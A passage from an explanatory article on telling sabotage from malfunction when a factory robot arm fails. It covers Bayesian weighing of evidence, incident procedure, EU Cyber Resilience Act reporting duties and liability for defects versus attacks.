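| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 9% | 0.2% |

With these figures, the assumption about independence matters more than a tenfold error in the prior. It is also easier to check, since someone can phone the supplier and ask whether a technician logged in that night. The engineers should still check the answer against the supplier's connection records, because a technician who had tampered with the arm might say the login was routine.

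Investigators can also count evidence twice in less obvious ways. If an engineer, an outside consultant and an automated detector all rely on the same log, their agreement adds little, because one false entry could mislead all of them. The prior can also already include some of the evidence. A factory that had received a threat might reasonably start from a prior of 1 in 1,000, but it could not then multiply by a likelihood ratio for the threat.

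### What successful mimicry does to the evidence

The connection and the software change both appear in digital records. The arm's movements are less useful for this calculation, because a saboteur imitating a breakdown chooses how the arm moves.

If a planted fault shifts the grasps exactly as a worn gearbox would, the shifted grasps are equally probable under sabotage and wear. The likelihood ratio is 1, so observing them doesn't change the odds. If the imitation were slightly imperfect, so that each of ten independent measurements was 1.2 times likelier under sabotage, the combined ratio would be about six, which would raise the probability of sabotage from 0.01% to 0.06%.

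Ordinary-looking damage can still count a little against sabotage, because some saboteurs are careless. Suppose half of them imitate wear perfectly and the other half never produce anything like it. A pattern that looks like wear then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability of sabotage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. More ordinary-looking wear could not lower it much further, because the careful half would produce the same pattern.

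The engineers therefore need evidence that the saboteur could not influence, such as the firewall's log, video stored on a separate computer, or a copy of the software that an outsider has kept since delivery. Such evidence can also make sabotage less likely. If a separate log would have recorded four out of five cases of sabotage and it contains nothing unusual, the probability of sabotage falls to about a fifth of what it was. But if the saboteur could have edited the log, a clean one is nearly as probable under sabotage as under an ordinary fault, so it barely changes the probability of sabotage.

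### Changed, harmful and intended

"Sabotage" combines three claims that need different evidence: that something was changed, that the change caused the failure, and that someone meant it to do harm.

| Verdict | What would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The software or its settings changed | A difference from a copy kept elsewhere | The change had no effect on the drops |
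| The change caused the drops | The drops stop with the old value and return with the new one | Somebody made a mistake |
| Someone intended harm | Evidence of who made the change, what they knew and why they made it | Other people helped, or other faults have innocent causes |

An accidental bug in last week's update, or a technician's typo in the calibration settings (2.0 instead of 0.2), would support the first two verdicts as fully as sabotage would.

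The engineers' confidence should fall as they move from one verdict to the next. Suppose they are 99% sure that the calibration value changed. If it did, they are 90% sure that the change caused the drops, and if the change caused the drops, they think there is a 30% chance that someone intended harm. The probability that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 27%. A manager who read only that the engineers were "99% sure about the change" could wrongly conclude that they were almost certain of sabotage.

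It would help to write the three verdicts separately in the incident report, each signed by a different person if necessary. The factory's engineers are well placed to judge whether the software changed and what the change did. They have no special skill in judging motives, so establishing intent may require interviews, records from other companies or the police.

An attacker can also cause a failure by changing something outside the robot. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who alters the lighting through a compromised networked lamp so that the robot's image recognition fails. The robot's software would match every trusted copy, and the failure would look like an ordinary lighting problem. The factory's new lamp is therefore worth examining if it has a network connection.

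### What each mistake would cost

If engineers miss real sabotage, the harm continues and may spread to other robots with the same software. They may also spend months replacing good parts. If they mistake a malfunction for sabotage, an innocent contractor may lose work, and employees may become less willing to admit mistakes. The real fault, such as a worn gearbox or a bad update, also remains in place because everyone has stopped looking for it.

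Even given these costs, different decisions need different levels of proof. Suppose that undetected sabotage would cost the factory €200,000 and that a specialist team charging €20,000 would be certain to find and stop it. The team is worth hiring if the probability of sabotage is above 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%. An engineer who counted the technician's visit twice, and so estimated the probability at 50% instead of 2%, would waste €20,000 by hiring the team. If the team would find only half of all sabotage, the threshold would be 20%.

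Saving the logs takes perhaps an hour and also helps the factory find ordinary faults, so the factory should do it however unlikely sabotage seems. Accusing someone should require much stronger evidence, because a wrong accusation harms that person and an accusation does little to protect the factory, which can restore the old calibration value and block the unknown computer without accusing anybody.

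The possibility of injury matters much more than the price of a few dropped parts. If people work within the arm's reach, even a small probability of a planted fault may justify keeping the arm switched off. The factory's arm stands behind a fence, which makes injury less likely, so the production lost to a needless shutdown deserves more weight.

Stopping a robot during surgery can itself cause trouble. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 536 reports of system errors in surgical robots. In 330 of these, the surgeons switched to a technique without the robot, and in 133 the hospital rescheduled the procedure. The researchers don't count a switch to another technique as an adverse event, but some teams had to troubleshoot with a patient on the table. A hospital should decide before the operation how the team would continue without the robot, so that the team can respond to an alarm before knowing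 whether it is real.

### Maintenance first or security first

Most of the production staff whom Ahmed and colleagues interviewed would start with maintenance, which makes sense because ordinary faults are much more common than sabotage. If one breakdown in 10,000 is sabotage, a factory that launched a full security investigation after every breakdown would investigate 9,999 ordinary faults for each real attack.

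The argument for involving security from the start is that a repair can destroy evidence and an intruder can use the delay, as the attackers did at Petro Rabigh. EU law also requires a manufacturer's first report of a severe security incident to state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because most of the cost of a security investigation comes after the first hour. A factory could follow one procedure that serves both:

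1. Stop the arm, keep people away and save the records before anyone restarts or repairs it.
2. Have a maintenance engineer and someone responsible for security build one timeline of failures, repairs, updates and connections.
3. Test the ordinary explanations one change at a time, and keep every part and file that comes off the robot.
4. Bring in security specialists if a finding meets a condition agreed in advance, such as a software change that nobody can explain, a disagreement between the robot's log and an independent camera, or a fault that returns after several repairs that should have worked.
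5. Ask everyone who worked on the robot what they changed, without suggesting that anyone did it on purpose.

The engineers should copy the logs before they question anyone, in case someone they question is able to delete the logs. The conditions for calling in specialists need to be written down before a breakdown, because a manager who wants a stopped line running again will find it easy to accept the first innocent explanation.

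### Reporting duties under EU law

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some security problems. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the act covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection. That would normally include a networked robot arm. Most of the act's other obligations begin on 11 December 2027. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, also titled *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duty already applies to products sold before that date, so the age of the factory's eight-month-old arm doesn't exempt it.

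The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, sets out two kinds of reportable event:

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| What it means | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a weakness in the product without the system owner's permission | An event that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could let malicious code in |
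| Within 24 hours | Early warning | Early warning, including whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts |
| Within 72 hours | General nature of the weakness and how the attacker used it, with any countermeasures | Nature of the incident and an initial assessment, with any countermeasures |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other countermeasure is available | Within a month after the 72-hour report, including the likely threat or root cause |

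The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. The European Commission published guidance on this in July 2026. According to Jones Day, the guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has given it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security. The guidance isn't binding, and the phrase doesn't correspond to a percentage.

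A manufacturer has to report a severe incident if it is reasonably certain that an intruder could run malicious code on the arm, even if nobody can prove intent or knows whether the code caused the drops. It can say in the early warning that it suspects a malicious act and give the likely cause later. A worn gearbox with no sign of a security problem would not normally be reportable.

The manufacturer files the report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report also goes to a national incident response team, and the manufacturer must inform affected users. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* notes that these duties apply in addition to any under other laws, such as data protection rules, and that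 the act excludes certain medical devices and motor vehicles.

The factory only uses the robot, so it has no duty to report under this act, but it should tell the manufacturer. It may also report voluntarily to the national team or to ENISA. The new website doesn't handle voluntary reports yet, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), so the factory would have to contact the team or ENISA directly.

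When a user voluntarily reports an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the national team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A factory that suspects someone at the manufacturer should therefore have its own copies of the logs and software in a safe place before it reports.

### Who is liable for a defect or an attack

If a robot injures someone, the victim may never learn whether a defect or an attack caused the injury. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja studied this problem for surgical robots under EU and Danish law, assuming that nobody can identify the attacker with certainty. They conclude that Danish law focuses on the harm to the patient and makes very little distinction between safety and security failures. A patient can also seek damages through a public compensation scheme, in which case the manufacturer is no longer a party to the claim.

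The difference matters more to the manufacturer. A dispute over a defect is about a flaw in the product, while a dispute over an attack is also about whether the manufacturer should have prevented the attack or limited its effects. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to identify foreseeable hazards and to develop software according to the state of the art. Those requirements don't mention attacks, but Ludvigsen and Nagaraja argue that they apply to attacks that could injure a patient. They rely partly on non-binding official guidance that treats security risks as possible safety risks.

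On their reading, a manufacturer can't escape liability just by showing that an attacker was involved, because the attacker may have used a weakness the manufacturer should have fixed. But the state of the art doesn't include defences the industry doesn't know about, and they consider it impossible to require protection against every attack by a nation state. A manufacturer would have a stronger legal defence if the attack used an unknown method than if it used a flaw the manufacturer had left unrepaired for a year.

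Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting an incident does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can still be liable for the weakness it reports.

The Danish analysis concerns injured patients and doesn't settle who would pay for the factory's spoiled parts and lost production. That would depend on national law and on the contracts with the supplier and the contractor. A contract that covers only "defects" could leave the factory arguing about whether a malicious update counts as one. When the factory buys its next robot, it could ask for a clause covering harmful software changes whatever the motive, and for access to the supplier's update and connection records after a failure.
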